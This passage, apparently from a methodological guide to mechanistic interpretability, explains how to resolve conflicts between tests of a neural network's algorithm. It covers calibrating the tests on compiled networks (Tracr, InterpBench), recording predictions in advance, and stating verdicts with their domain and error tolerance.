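| Interventions and a compact proof | Predictions hold, but the guarantee is near zero | An incomplete explanation or needlessly pessimistic proof | Find the step that loses most of the guarantee |
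| A simplified network on familiar and new inputs | Agrees with the original, then differs | The simplification removed something the network needs, or corrected a flaw | Refit it on both sets of inputs |
| A circuit's faithfulness on old prompts and new ones | High, then more accurate than the network | The circuit lacks routes that matter on the new prompts | Find the circuit again on the new prompts |
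| Accuracy and an internal test | High, then low | A shortcut, mismatched prompts or an uncalibrated test | Run both on the same prompts |

The first step is to run both tests on the same inputs, which takes little effort and can resolve the conflict. In the SQL case, this means scoring both models on the 100 pairs of prompts that the internal test used. If the tests still disagree, the investigator can change one property of the inputs at a time. Refitting a simplification on a wider range of inputs may also help, though Friedman and colleagues caution that it could still miss features that vary little but matter for generalization.

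The next step is to calibrate each test on networks whose algorithm is known. Tracr can produce such networks by compiling programs written in RASP into transformer weights. InterpBench provides transformers trained to implement known circuits, and these transformers are closer to ordinary networks than compiled ones are.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calibrated a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm. The researchers wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting the numbers and two by counting them. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different weights and designs. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy didn't indicate which program a network followed. The test gave high scores to networks with the same program. Scores averaged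 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

On indirect object identification, the test gave average scores of 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the test creates variants of a language model by altering components outside its known circuit. The prompts with two repeated names suggest that this circuit can be incomplete, and if it is, some of the variants may not use the same algorithm.

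Calibrating a test also requires networks that lack the algorithm. The networks trained on addition modulo 53 served this purpose for the coset account. For the SQL test, the model trained without a schema is a rough substitute. It passed on 59% of pairs, compared with 76% for the model trained with one, so a single pass favours schema checking by only about 1.3 to 1.

Investigators should then write down each account's predictions before running the decisive test. S2 hacking would have counted as a success if the prediction were that the circuit would do well on the new prompts, but as a failure if it were that the circuit would make the same errors as the network. The predictions should also differ between the accounts, as they did for the output weights of the coset neurons but not for the logits.

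A verdict should state its domain, its level of detail and how much error it tolerates. "Networks combine permutations by means of cosets" leaves out all three. A more precise verdict is that, for 45 of 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, an account of individual neurons with shared position values is accurate enough to guarantee correct answers on at least 95% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles. This verdict does not cover six-card shuffles or explain how the other 55 networks work.
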